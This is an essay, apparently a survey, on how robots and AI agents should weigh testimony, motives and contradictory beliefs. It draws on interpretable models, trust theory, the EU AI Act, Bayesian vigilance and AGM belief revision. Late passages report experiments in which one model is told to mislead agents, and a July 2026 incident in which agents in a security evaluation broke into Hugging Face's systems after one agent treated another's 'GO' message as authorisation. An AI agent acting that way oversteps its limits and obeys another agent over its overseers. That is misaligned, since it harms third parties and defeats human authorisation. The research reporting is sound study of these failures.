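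Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS produced one from Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 factors. She also notes that if staff mistype 1% of entries on such long forms, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.

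CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy one would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, though CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

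Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She says complicated and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data come as a table of meaningful features. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results mattered more, because they helped the team find and fix problems in the data. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

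Rudin therefore disagrees with those who would accept any program that passes its trials, but much of the disagreement is about facts. Their argument holds only where the opaque program is more accurate, and Rudin says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs one. Her weaker proposal would help to resolve the question task by task. It would also be better to compare patients' health than the programs' accuracy. A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and the patient acts on it, so a slightly less accurate program that doctors can understand might still leave patients healthier.

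Readable models also have limits. The robot has to interpret the nurse's remark about the lift from sound, which takes a far more complex program than three rules about age and prior offences. Rudin holds that designers can make even image-processing programs partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but she counts this among the harder problems. A readable rule may also be a poor reason for a decision. If a judge relied on the three rules, a 19-year-old man in jail would learn that the model had counted his age and sex against him, and he could fairly answer that this does not justify keeping him there.

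Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also depends on her defining an explanation as a second model meant to replace the first. Most explanations aren't like that. A robot that says "The lift didn't come, so I took the ramp" leaves out nearly everything it computed, but what it says can still be true. Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that someone has fitted to a machine's outputs from outside, but it doesn't apply to an account that the robot draws from a record of the decision itself.

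### Reliance without trust

A further objection concerns people's trust in the robot, whereas the discussion so far has mostly been about the robot's trust in people. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) disputes a call by a group of experts advising the European Commission for "trustworthy AI" and a relationship of trust with it. Ryan argues that artificial intelligence has neither the motives nor the responsibility that richer accounts of trust require. He accepts that it meets the conditions of a thinner, purely rational account, which is similar to the risk-assessment views, but he calls this reliance, not trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly argues that medical systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

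*In AI We Trust* warns that talk of trustworthy machines draws attention away from the people who develop and use them. If the hospital robot tells the patient in pain, "I'm sorry, I thought your dose was due at four," she may forgive the robot or resent it, and never ask who entered the wrong time or who decided that a robot should set the order of deliveries. This mistake becomes easier to make as machines explain themselves more like colleagues.

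Israelsen and Ahmed answer that people do come to trust machines, as several studies have found, and that designers should therefore make sure they trust them appropriately. This is true as psychology, but it doesn't meet Ryan's objection, because people can trust a thing that is not a fit object of trust. Devitt gives a better answer. She borrows from management research a model in which trust depends on competence and integrity:

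T = f(C, I)

Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, and integrity covers motives, honesty and character. Devitt suggests that users could base their trust on the reliability of the machine and the integrity of the organisation that built it. The machine would have to work, and its makers would have to report honestly to regulators how it works. The machine itself may then not need to seem honest or well-meaning.

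Magnus largely agrees with Ryan about chatbots. When we trust what people tell us, we assume that they know what they are talking about and mean what they say. Magnus argues that neither assumption fits chatbots, because they lack beliefs in the usual sense. He also considers a looser sense of trust, in which people trust an object when they stop asking whether it works, as a climber might with a rope, but he thinks chatbots have not earned that. However, someone who reads a chatbot's answer must still decide whether to believe it, and calling that decision reliance rather than trust does not make it any easier.

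Likewise, the doctor who agrees to rely on the robot without trusting it still has to decide whether to wait for it or send a porter, and she needs the same information as before. Ryan's concern about responsibility gives explanation a further use. If the robot isn't responsible for the late medicine, people need its records to find out whether the designer, the technician or the ward was at fault. Those records must show what the robot believed, where the belief came from and what the robot did about it.

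### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives some people the right to an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes certain uses in recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The right applies when the decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

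An error rate alone would hardly satisfy this right, nor would a proof that the system meets its specification. But the wording doesn't require the machine itself to give the explanation. A guide for organisations, *EU AI Act Article 86*, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the comparable article of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated ones. Rudin complained that the data protection law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The AI Act's phrase "clear and meaningful" doesn't obviously settle this. The right is also narrow. It almost certainly doesn't cover a robot's choice between a lift and a ramp, and the patient waiting in pain could probably invoke it only if the software that ranked the deliveries counted as emergency triage.

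It is less clear than it should be when the right applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the amendment kept the general date but moved certain obligations, including the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements those systems must meet. For systems listed in Annex III, these now apply from 2 December 2027, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

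Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not cover. Read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it gives people rights only in relation to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rule that makes the listed systems high-risk. An organisation could argue that no system will be high-risk until December 2027. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers to the list, which already exists. The amended text does not resolve this disagreement.

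Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect are exempt from most of the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption's wording suggests that it covers Article 86. If it does, a person refused a loan by a private lender that used an old, unchanged system to help it decide might have no right to an explanation under the Act, even after December 2027.

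## Deciding whom to trust

The hospital robot was late because it believed the nurse who said the lift worked. It could have decided how far to believe her by counting how often her past reports, or those of other nurses, had turned out to be true. Or it could have considered what she was likely to know and what she wanted, and then estimated how likely someone in her position was to say the lift worked if it didn't. The first method has the advantage of not needing a model of what nurses know and want, but because it relies on past reports, it can miss a speaker's new reason to mislead.

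### A nurse who may be guessing

In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a partly reliable source, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind it is dealing with. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise both its belief in what the source said and its trust in the source.

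Suppose that the robot has read the maintenance log and gives a probability of only 0.1 to "the lift works". It also gives a probability of 0.7 to the nurse's being reliable. Now imagine 1,000 mornings like this one. On 100 of them the lift works. A reliable nurse says "yes" on 70 of those, and a guessing nurse says "yes" on half of the other 30, which makes 85. On the 900 mornings when the lift is broken, a reliable nurse never says "yes", but a guessing nurse says it on half of 270 mornings, which makes 135. So the robot would hear "yes" on 220 mornings in all, and

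belief that the lift works = 85 / 220 ≈ 0.39

trust that the nurse is reliable = 70 / 220 ≈ 0.32

The nurse's answer has nearly quadrupled the robot's belief in the lift and more than halved its trust in her. Both changes occur because her claim was improbable to begin with, and many of the people who make an improbable claim are guessing.

Now a second nurse, whom the robot trusts just as much at the start, independently says that the lift works. The belief rises to about 0.78. The robot's trust in the first nurse also recovers, because someone else has backed her up. A third nurse takes it past where it started:

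| Nurses who have said "yes" | Belief that the lift works | Trust in the first nurse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Trust in the first nurse falls and then rises. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested whether people revise their trust in this way when several sources report something unlikely, and found support for the model. They also studied sources that are only partly independent because they share a background. If the second nurse knew about the lift only because the first had told her, her "yes" should leave the robot at 0.39. Likewise, an agent that reads ten web pages copied from one press release should treat them as one source.

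The model is crude in ways that affect the numbers. It assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake, so if the robot learned for certain that the lift was broken, its trust in the nurse would drop to zero. It also assumes that an unreliable source answers at random, which people who don't know the answer rarely do. Suppose that an unreliable nurse always says "yes", perhaps to end the conversation. Then "yes" is weaker evidence, and the robot's belief rises from 0.1 to only 0.27. The model can account for a bias like this, but someone has to specify it.

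### When a surprising claim costs its source credibility

People seem to judge speakers by what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people rated how reliable someone was, from 0 to 10, before and after hearing them make a claim. Sources who made expected claims, such as that the best remedy for a severe cough is to drink a lot, gained about half a point. Sources who made unexpected ones, such as that the best remedy is valium, lost about 1.1 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims again raised trust, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive.

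A source can lose credibility with people merely by surprising them. In a further experiment, which never mentioned reliability, some of the 416 participants first heard a source make an expected claim and others heard an unexpected one. All then rated the same neutral second claim, for example that an invented medicine can prevent heart attacks. Those who had heard the expected claim found the second one more convincing, by about 0.6 points out of 10. Nobody had told the participants that the unexpected claims were false, and other participants in the research had given such claims some credence.

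Collins and colleagues also found that people may treat a source as worse than random. People believed a claim about coughs less after learning that it came from "a drug addict", and the same happened with a similar claim from another source meant to seem unreliable. The Bovens and Hartmann model cannot produce this effect, because its least reliable source answers at random. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson can, because it allows for anti-reliable sources, whose statements are evidence for the opposite. A used-car dealer who praises one car over another might be such a source. But a person's drug addiction is little evidence of whether they know how to treat a cough. A machine that learned whom to trust by copying people's reactions could also copy their prejudices.

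A listener that judges sources by their claims uses its own beliefs as the standard, and those may be what the source is trying to correct. If the log was out of date, the robot's belief of 0.1 was badly wrong, and the nurse lost more than half of her credibility for telling the truth. The robot then trusts her less on other topics too. Suppose she next says that a patient has moved to another bed, which the robot had thought as likely as not. With its original trust in her, the robot would have raised its belief to 0.85, but now it raises it to only 0.66.

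Conversely, a source can gain trust by repeating what the listener already thinks. If the robot had started 90% confident that the lift worked, the same "yes" would have raised its trust in the nurse from 0.70 to 0.81. A con artist could exploit this by saying a few obvious things first.

In simulations of both models, an agent that couldn't check the answers received ten reports from one source and revised its belief and its trust after each. Its final beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of an agent that kept its trust fixed at about two thirds. If it started out mildly trusting a source that consistently lied, it generally failed to find out, because the lies agreed with one another and it had nothing else to compare them with. It did better when it knew in advance how often claims of that kind were true, but it still made many errors.

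Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call some recent results for Olsson's model "disastrous". Their own simulations, which followed agents over time, were somewhat more favourable to agents that talk to each other and adjust their trust, though they say it is much less clear how to interpret this result.

The order in which a robot hears reports can also affect what it believes. Suppose one nurse gives two answers about the lift at the same moment, "yes" and "no". If the robot considers both answers together, the Bovens and Hartmann model implies that she is guessing, and the robot's belief returns to 0.1. But if the robot revises its belief and trust after each answer, and uses the results as its starting point for the next, it ends at 0.25 if it hears "yes" first and 0.16 if it hears "no" first, even though the evidence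 is the same. To avoid this, the robot would have to keep every past report and recalculate from all of them each time, which it could do for one lift but perhaps not for everything it hears.

In a group, the same habit can keep people apart. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models agents who are less sure of someone's evidence the further that person's beliefs are from their own. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) gives the following rule for an agent who isn't sure that the reported evidence is real:

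new belief = (belief if the evidence is real) × (trust in the evidence) + (belief if it is not) × (1 − trust in the evidence)

Suppose an agent would be 80% confident of a hypothesis if certain evidence were real and 40% confident if it weren't. Before hearing any report, the agent thinks the evidence is 75% likely, which makes it 70% confident of the hypothesis. If a like-minded colleague reports the evidence and the agent trusts the report at 90%, its confidence rises to 76%. If an opponent reports the same evidence and the agent trusts the report at only 50%, its confidence falls to 60%, lower than if the opponent had said nothing.

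A listener should still take surprise into account. A text message from a family member asking for money may make you worry about them, while the same message from an acquaintance may make you suspect a scam. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) uses this example to show what ordinary Bayesian updating misses when it assumes that a message comes from its apparent source. Suppose that relatives and acquaintances are both ten times as likely to ask for money when they need it as when they don't, but that acquaintances ask a hundredth as often as relatives. If you are sure that the message is genuine, it is equally good evidence of need in both cases, because only the ratio of ten to one matters. But suppose that 1% of senders are scammers, who always ask. If 10% of your relatives and acquaintances need money, and half of the relatives in need ask for it, the chance of a scam is about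 10% when the message seems to come from a relative and 91% when it seems to come from an acquaintance.

Surprise is useful here because the listener knows something about how often different people ask for money. The robot has a weaker reason to lower its trust in the nurse when she contradicts an old log. It could reasonably wait until it has called the lift before changing its trust in her. If the lift comes, its trust should rise to 0.82 whatever it believed before. *Whom to trust?* notes that labels such as "expert" can mislead as badly as the messages they come with. This is a reason to judge sources by their accuracy, which works best when the listener can check it.

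### What the speaker wants

Neither of these models includes a speaker's motives. Psychologists usually distinguish a speaker's competence, which is how likely they are to know the truth about the matter, from their benevolence, which is how much weight they give the listener's interests against their own. For example, a nurse can be competent to report on the lift and still want the robot out of her way. Adjusting how much one believes a speaker based on both competence and benevolence is called vigilance.

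Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how an ideal listener would take motives into account. They start with how the speaker values each action that the listener might take:

R(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

R_L(a) is what the listener gets from action a, and R_S(a) is what the speaker gets if the listener does it. The number λ is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about themselves. The speaker then tends to say whatever will lead a trusting listener to do something the speaker values:

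P(u) ∝ exp( β × Σ R(a) × π(a | u) )

Here u is what the speaker says, and π(a | u) is the chance that a trusting listener does a after hearing it. The sum runs over all the actions open to the listener. The larger β is, the more consistently the speaker chooses the most rewarding thing to say. Finally, a vigilant listener reasons backwards from what the speaker said to what is probably true:

P(R_L | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

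This time the sum runs over the possible values of R_S and λ. That is, the listener estimates how likely the speaker would have been to say this if the advice were good and if it were bad, given what the speaker may want.

Suppose the robot puts the chance that the lift works at 50%. Taking the lift is worth 1 to the robot if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The ramp is slow but certain, and is worth 0.5. The nurse gives the robot's interests and her own equal weight (λ = 0.5), and β is 10. If she gains nothing either way, she will recommend a working lift 92% of the time and a broken one 8% of the time. So when she recommends the lift, the robot should be 92% confident that it works.

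Now suppose the corridor is crowded and it is worth 1 to her if the robot leaves by the lift. She will recommend a working lift almost every time, but also a broken one 92% of the time. Her advice is now almost no evidence that the lift works, and the robot should be only 52% confident that it does. Her wish for a clear corridor "explains away" the recommendation, because it gives her a reason to recommend the lift whether or not it works.

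How much her incentive matters depends on her benevolence. If λ is 0.9, the robot can still be 97% confident after her advice, even though she wants it gone, because she would rarely send it to a broken lift just to gain some space.

### Do people reason this way?

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 people. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments. In the first, 626 people in the United States imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card story, for example, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a card and stood to receive nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. Participants rated how good they thought the card was for each of the 16 combinations of adviser and bonus. They also rated how much each adviser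 cared about them and how much each bonus would matter to the adviser.

People believed advice less when the adviser stood to gain more, but this effect was weaker when they thought the adviser cared about them. Their average ratings closely matched the model's predictions, with correlations of .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the prescription, where 1 would be a perfect match. For individuals, the average correlation was only .60. The researchers had also tuned three of the model's parameters to the data.

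A much simpler rule did about as well as the full model in this experiment. It subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence and has no parameters to tune. The rule scored slightly better on the researchers' measure of overall fit, though each explained about 32% of the variation in people's answers. The full model was better at predicting how incentives and benevolence interact. Still, the results are fairly consistent with the view that people just follow a rule of thumb such as "believe people less if they're getting paid".

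The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the full model from the simple rule by using similar stories in which what was good for the adviser was also good for the listener. For instance, the credit card company now split the bonus equally between the adviser and the person who signed up. A larger bonus made people believe the advice more, as the full model implies, whereas the simple rule implies that they should still believe it less. The full model's correlation with people's average answers was .96 in all three stories, while the simple rule's ranged from −.21 to −.59.

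A rule of thumb that adds the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted the second experiment, but no single rule of this kind fits both. People might switch between rules, though to switch correctly they would have to understand whose interests the bonus serves. The researchers explained to participants that the rewards went together, and excluded 83 people who didn't grasp this. The experiment therefore shows what people do once they understand an incentive, but not how often they understand one in ordinary life.

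These experiments are about how people combine motives they already know or have guessed. The robot would have to estimate λ for a stranger it meets in a corridor, and a bad estimate can do harm. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that political opponents may draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony because each assumes that the other side's speakers are selfish. If the robot wrongly decided that nurses care only about their corridors, it would discard good advice from all of them.

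### What a score can and can't do

A robot that keeps score might start as if it had seen the nurse be right twice and wrong once, and then add each report that it manages to check. Its estimate of her reliability would be

(times right + 2) / (times right + times wrong + 3)

After 50 correct reports and no wrong ones, the estimate is 52/53, or about 98%. Unlike the robot's guesses about her motives, new evidence corrects this estimate, as long as the robot can find out whether her reports were true. The estimate may be all the robot needs for an instrument such as a thermometer, which has no motives.

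But suppose the nurse gave all 50 reports in a quiet corridor. On the first crowded day, when she has a reason to send the robot away, her score is still 98%. If the robot kept separate scores for quiet and crowded corridors, it would eventually learn that her advice is worse in crowded ones, but it would need a reason to divide the reports by crowding rather than by the day of the week or the colour of her uniform. A designer would choose crowding because of a belief about what nurses want. A program could instead try every division to find which predicts best, but it would need many checked reports, and the robot would be misled many times in the meantime.

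The split bonus is even harder to handle with a score. A robot that had learned from a thousand cases that larger bonuses go with worse advice would draw the wrong conclusion the first time the adviser had to share the bonus. A robot could get this right without having seen any cases if it represented what each party stood to gain.

So I think... the two methods do different jobs, and a robot that has to deal with people would do well to use both.

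When the nurse is new or her situation has changed, the robot can start from a view of her motives, then correct that view as it checks her reports. The robot that Vinanzi and colleagues built, which learned to tell helpers from trickers, worked roughly like this. A robot can also use suspicion to decide when to check. Calling the lift takes a minute, so the hospital robot can try it even if it doubts the nurse's word, as long as it doesn't wait long. It should get better evidence before acting on a doubtful report that a patient has changed beds.

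### Language models as listeners

Language-model agents read a lot of text by people who want something from the reader. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments to test whether the models take these motives into account.

The first tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant them to see. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player, who had a harder picture with the same answer, then either received the first player's advice or secretly saw the first player's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both roles, moved further towards an answer they had spied on than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. But when the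 models reasoned step by step before answering, the other player influenced them more, and usually much more than another player influences people.

The second experiment gave models the stories about credit cards, houses and prescriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B gave answers that correlated with people's at between .92 and .94. Their answers also fitted the model by Oktar and colleagues well, at between .79 and .91. Three small models (Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma 3-4B) did worse. So did three models trained to reason at length before answering:

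| Reasoning model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | .71 | .86 |
| o3-mini | .72 | .71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .33 | .64 |

DeepSeek-R1 did reasonably well when someone recommended a product to it directly, correlating at .79 with the rational model. The correlation fell to −.14 when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, a role closer to what people use assistants for.

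For the third experiment, the researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B to rate how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how far viewers could trust the channel. They then checked whether each model's product ratings followed from its own ratings of the channel's incentives and trustworthiness. They mostly did not, as all correlations with the rational model were below .2 and several were close to zero. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, significantly in 8 of 12 comparisons, but the highest was only .31. The fit was generally better for short segments than for long ones, which suggests that other details distract the models.

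The experiment shows that good answers about simple stories are weak evidence that a model will take motives into account in ordinary text. The low correlations don't show that the models were misled, though. Nobody measured how good the products were, so a model could have judged a product correctly and still failed this test of consistency. A segment may also contain sound evidence about a product that the rational model ignores. Since every channel had a sponsor, incentives may have varied less than when they ranged from nothing to $1,000, which alone would lower the correlations.

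Newer models have their own problems with bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B as agents. The agents had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5, which had the right answer, advised them. The researchers told it to help in some runs and to mislead in others, without telling the agents which.

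The agents alone solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points. Agents that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting misleading advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the agents gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. So they could often tell that advice was bad but followed it anyway. The researchers suspect that training models to please users has made them too trusting, which would connect this failure to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. The experiment was small, with only 4 website tasks and 10 of each other type, but misleading advice lowered the success rate of every model.

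Robinson and colleagues then wrapped the agent in a program that separates judging advice from acting on it. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. A second rates that action without seeing the adviser's words, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The program uses the rating to update λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, and follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how well the agent does alone. The program recovered about 36 of the 41 points lost to misleading advice, twice as many as a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. But it also lost about 17 of the 20 points that helpful advice had added.

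The program's arithmetic helps to explain why. With the settings that the researchers used, λ starts at 0.5, and after one piece of advice with a positive rating v it becomes

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 v²

An agent that solves 70% of tasks alone will therefore follow a first piece of advice against its own judgement only if it rates the advice at about 0.9 or higher, but the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54. In the shopping and coding tasks, where the agent makes a single decision, the program mostly protects the agent by having it ignore the adviser. The program also judges the adviser by the agent's own opinion of the advice so, like the robot that marked down an honest nurse, it will mistake an adviser who knows something the agent doesn't for a bad one.

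When a message gives an instruction or permission, the agent receiving it needs to ask whether the sender has the authority to do so. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board that the agents shared and set a deadline of six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. A perfect record of accuracy would not have made "GO" a reason to act, since an instruction is neither true nor false, and good intentions would not have given the second agent the authority to grant permission.

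## Repairing beliefs that contradict each other

The hospital robot believed the nurse and called the lift. Five minutes later it is still waiting, and it has three beliefs that can't all be true:

- If the lift works, it comes within a minute.
- The lift works.
- The lift has not come in five minutes.

Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so the robot would miss the contradiction if it only compared them in pairs. It can't safely keep all three, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The first two beliefs imply that the lift has come, so the robot can infer that either the lift has come or the ward is on fire. Since it also believes that the lift has not come, it can then conclude that the ward is on fire.

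The robot could resolve the contradiction in several ways. It could give up the nurse's claim and take the ramp. It could give up the rule, since even a working lift may be slow at visiting time. It could doubt its own observation, because its clock may run fast or the doors may have opened on the other side. It could give up more than one of the three. It could also decide that the lift worked when the nurse spoke and has broken down since, in which case she made no mistake.

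When beliefs contradict each other, philosophers have mostly recommended changing as little as possible. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2015), in *Domino effects in causal contradictions*, quote an example from Peter Gärdenfors, one of the originators of the AGM theory. You believe that everyone in a bank after four o'clock was an employee and that all employees are honest. Then you learn that someone stole money there during that time. You have to give up one of the two beliefs, but giving up both would lose information unnecessarily. Psychologists have found that people often look for an explanation of the conflict instead, and once they have one, they may give up more than logic requires.

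### What the AGM theory requires

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published their theory in 1985. It treats K, the robot's set of beliefs, as containing everything that follows from those beliefs. As before, K + p is the result of simply adding a sentence p, and K * p is the result of revising by p. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows from X. The six basic postulates for revision are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
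|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The robot believes whatever follows from its revised beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | It believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond what follows from p and its old beliefs together. |
| Vacuity | if ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing it believes, it gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | It doesn't end in contradiction unless p contradicts itself. |
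| Extensionality | if p and q are equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of p makes no difference. |

Two further postulates cover compound sentences. Revising by "p and q" should give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q is consistent with the result of the first step.

Before the wait, the robot believed the rule and the nurse's claim, and therefore that the lift would come. The new sentence is "the lift has not come". Success requires the robot to believe this sentence, and Consistency then requires it to give up the rule or the nurse's claim, but none of the eight postulates determines which.

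The eight postulates don't guarantee that the change will be small. Full meet revision satisfies all of them, yet whenever a new sentence contradicts the old beliefs, it discards everything except the new sentence and what follows from it. If a robot that revised its beliefs this way expected a lift to be on time and then learned it was late, it would also forget which ward it was going to.

To choose between the permitted revisions, the robot needs a ranking. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how firmly the believer holds them, which he called epistemic entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched. Ranking whole situations by how implausible they are does the same job:

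| Situation | Implausibility |
|---|---|
| The lift works and comes | 0 |
| The lift is broken and doesn't come | 1 |
| The lift works but doesn't come | 2 |
| The lift is broken but comes | 3 |

The robot believes whatever holds in the least implausible situations that fit the evidence. When the lift fails to come, only the two middle rows remain, and the robot concludes that the lift is broken. It keeps the rule and gives up the nurse's claim. If the two middle rows changed places, it would keep her claim and give up the rule. If they had the same rank, it would suspend judgement about both and believe only that one of them is wrong. Suspending judgement is often sensible when nothing favours either belief, contrary to what the bank example suggests.

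So the ranking largely determines which beliefs the robot gives up, but the theory doesn't supply it. The robot could base the ranking on its estimate of the nurse's reliability and its records of how long the lift usually takes. It will also need a new ranking for the next surprise, and the AGM postulates don't limit how the new ranking relates to the old one. Two robots with the same beliefs can therefore react differently to the next report.

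### When keeping more is a mistake

A postulate for contraction called recovery is meant to save information, but it can save too much. It requires the robot to regain all its original beliefs if it removes a belief and later adds it back. Suppose the log had listed a burnt-out motor, from which the robot inferred that the lift was broken. When the nurse persuades it that the lift isn't broken, it also has to drop its belief that the motor is burnt out. Later a porter tells it that the lift is broken because a door has jammed. Recovery then requires the robot to believe again that the motor is burnt out, although nobody has given it a new reason to. Logicians have long disputed recovery because of cases like this, and the theory of revision can do without it.

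The theory also assumes that the world stays the same while the robot learns about it. Suppose the hospital has two lifts, and the robot knows that exactly one is running but not which. If it learns that lift A isn't running, it should conclude that lift B is. But if it learns that an engineer has just switched lift A off, it should conclude nothing about lift B, because A may have been the one that was running. Logicians call the second case an update and treat it separately from revision. A robot that treated an update as a revision might wait for lift B when neither lift is running.

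The objection to Success applies to the robot's own sensors as well as to what people tell it. If its camera is dirty, it can't be sure that the lift hasn't come. In *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, Kampik and Gabbay leave the AGM postulates out of their account of intelligent reasoning because of Success.

### Staying close to the old probabilities

A robot that uses probabilities doesn't have to give up any belief entirely. Suppose it is 80% confident that the lift works. It also expects a working lift to come within five minutes 95% of the time and a broken one never to come. In 100 such cases, the lift would work and come within five minutes in 76, work but not come in 4, and be broken in 20. If five minutes pass without a lift, only the last 24 cases are still possible. The lift works in 4 of them, so the robot's confidence falls to about 17%.

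If the dirty camera leaves the robot only 90% sure that the lift hasn't come, it can average the two possibilities:

belief that the lift works = 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 25%

Both results follow from a probabilistic version of minimal change, in which the robot adopts the new probabilities that fit the evidence and lie closest to the old ones. Oaksford and Chater (2020), in *New Paradigms in the Psychology of Reasoning*, describe this approach. One common measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler distance:

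D = Σ new(s) × log( new(s) / old(s) )

The sum runs over all the situations s that the robot considers possible.

The robot's conclusion still depends on the probabilities it started with. In a hospital where working lifts were late 30% of the time, the same wait would leave it 55% confident that the lift works, instead of 17%. The starting probabilities determine how the robot revises its beliefs in response to new evidence, as the ranking does in the AGM theory.

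The calculation also leaves the robot's 95% figure for working lifts unchanged, though a long wait may be some reason to lower it. Oaksford and Chater point out that the usual methods for updating probabilities assume that such figures stay fixed, so they can't determine a new one. They favour minimising distance partly because it can handle a change in the rule itself.

However, it can handle that change strangely. Suppose an engineer tells the robot that working lifts now come within five minutes only half the time. This doesn't seem to bear on whether this particular lift is working. But minimising D lowers the robot's confidence that the lift works from 80% to 64%, because the less probable a working lift is, the less D increases when the robot changes its beliefs about working lifts. Swapping "old" and "new" in the formula gives another reasonable measure of distance, and minimising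 that measure leaves the figure at 80%. The instruction to choose the closest probabilities is therefore incomplete until someone decides how to measure closeness, and that decision can change the result.

Oaksford and Chater argue that logic and probability can tell us when beliefs conflict and what would count as resolving the conflict, but not which resolution to prefer. If you turn the key and the car doesn't start, either an empty tank or a key you didn't fully turn would reconcile the facts.

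### Which beliefs people give up

How people choose is partly a matter of psychology. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004), in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency*, proposed that they go through three steps:

1. They try to imagine a single possibility in which everything they have heard is true. If they can't, they judge the claims inconsistent.
2. If an undeniable fact caused the trouble, they give up any claim that is obviously dubious or that contradicts the fact by itself. Otherwise they give up a claim that doesn't match the fact as they picture it.
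3. They use what they know about causes to explain how the inconsistency arose.

The researchers wrote a computer program that follows these steps, and they report experiments in support of each.

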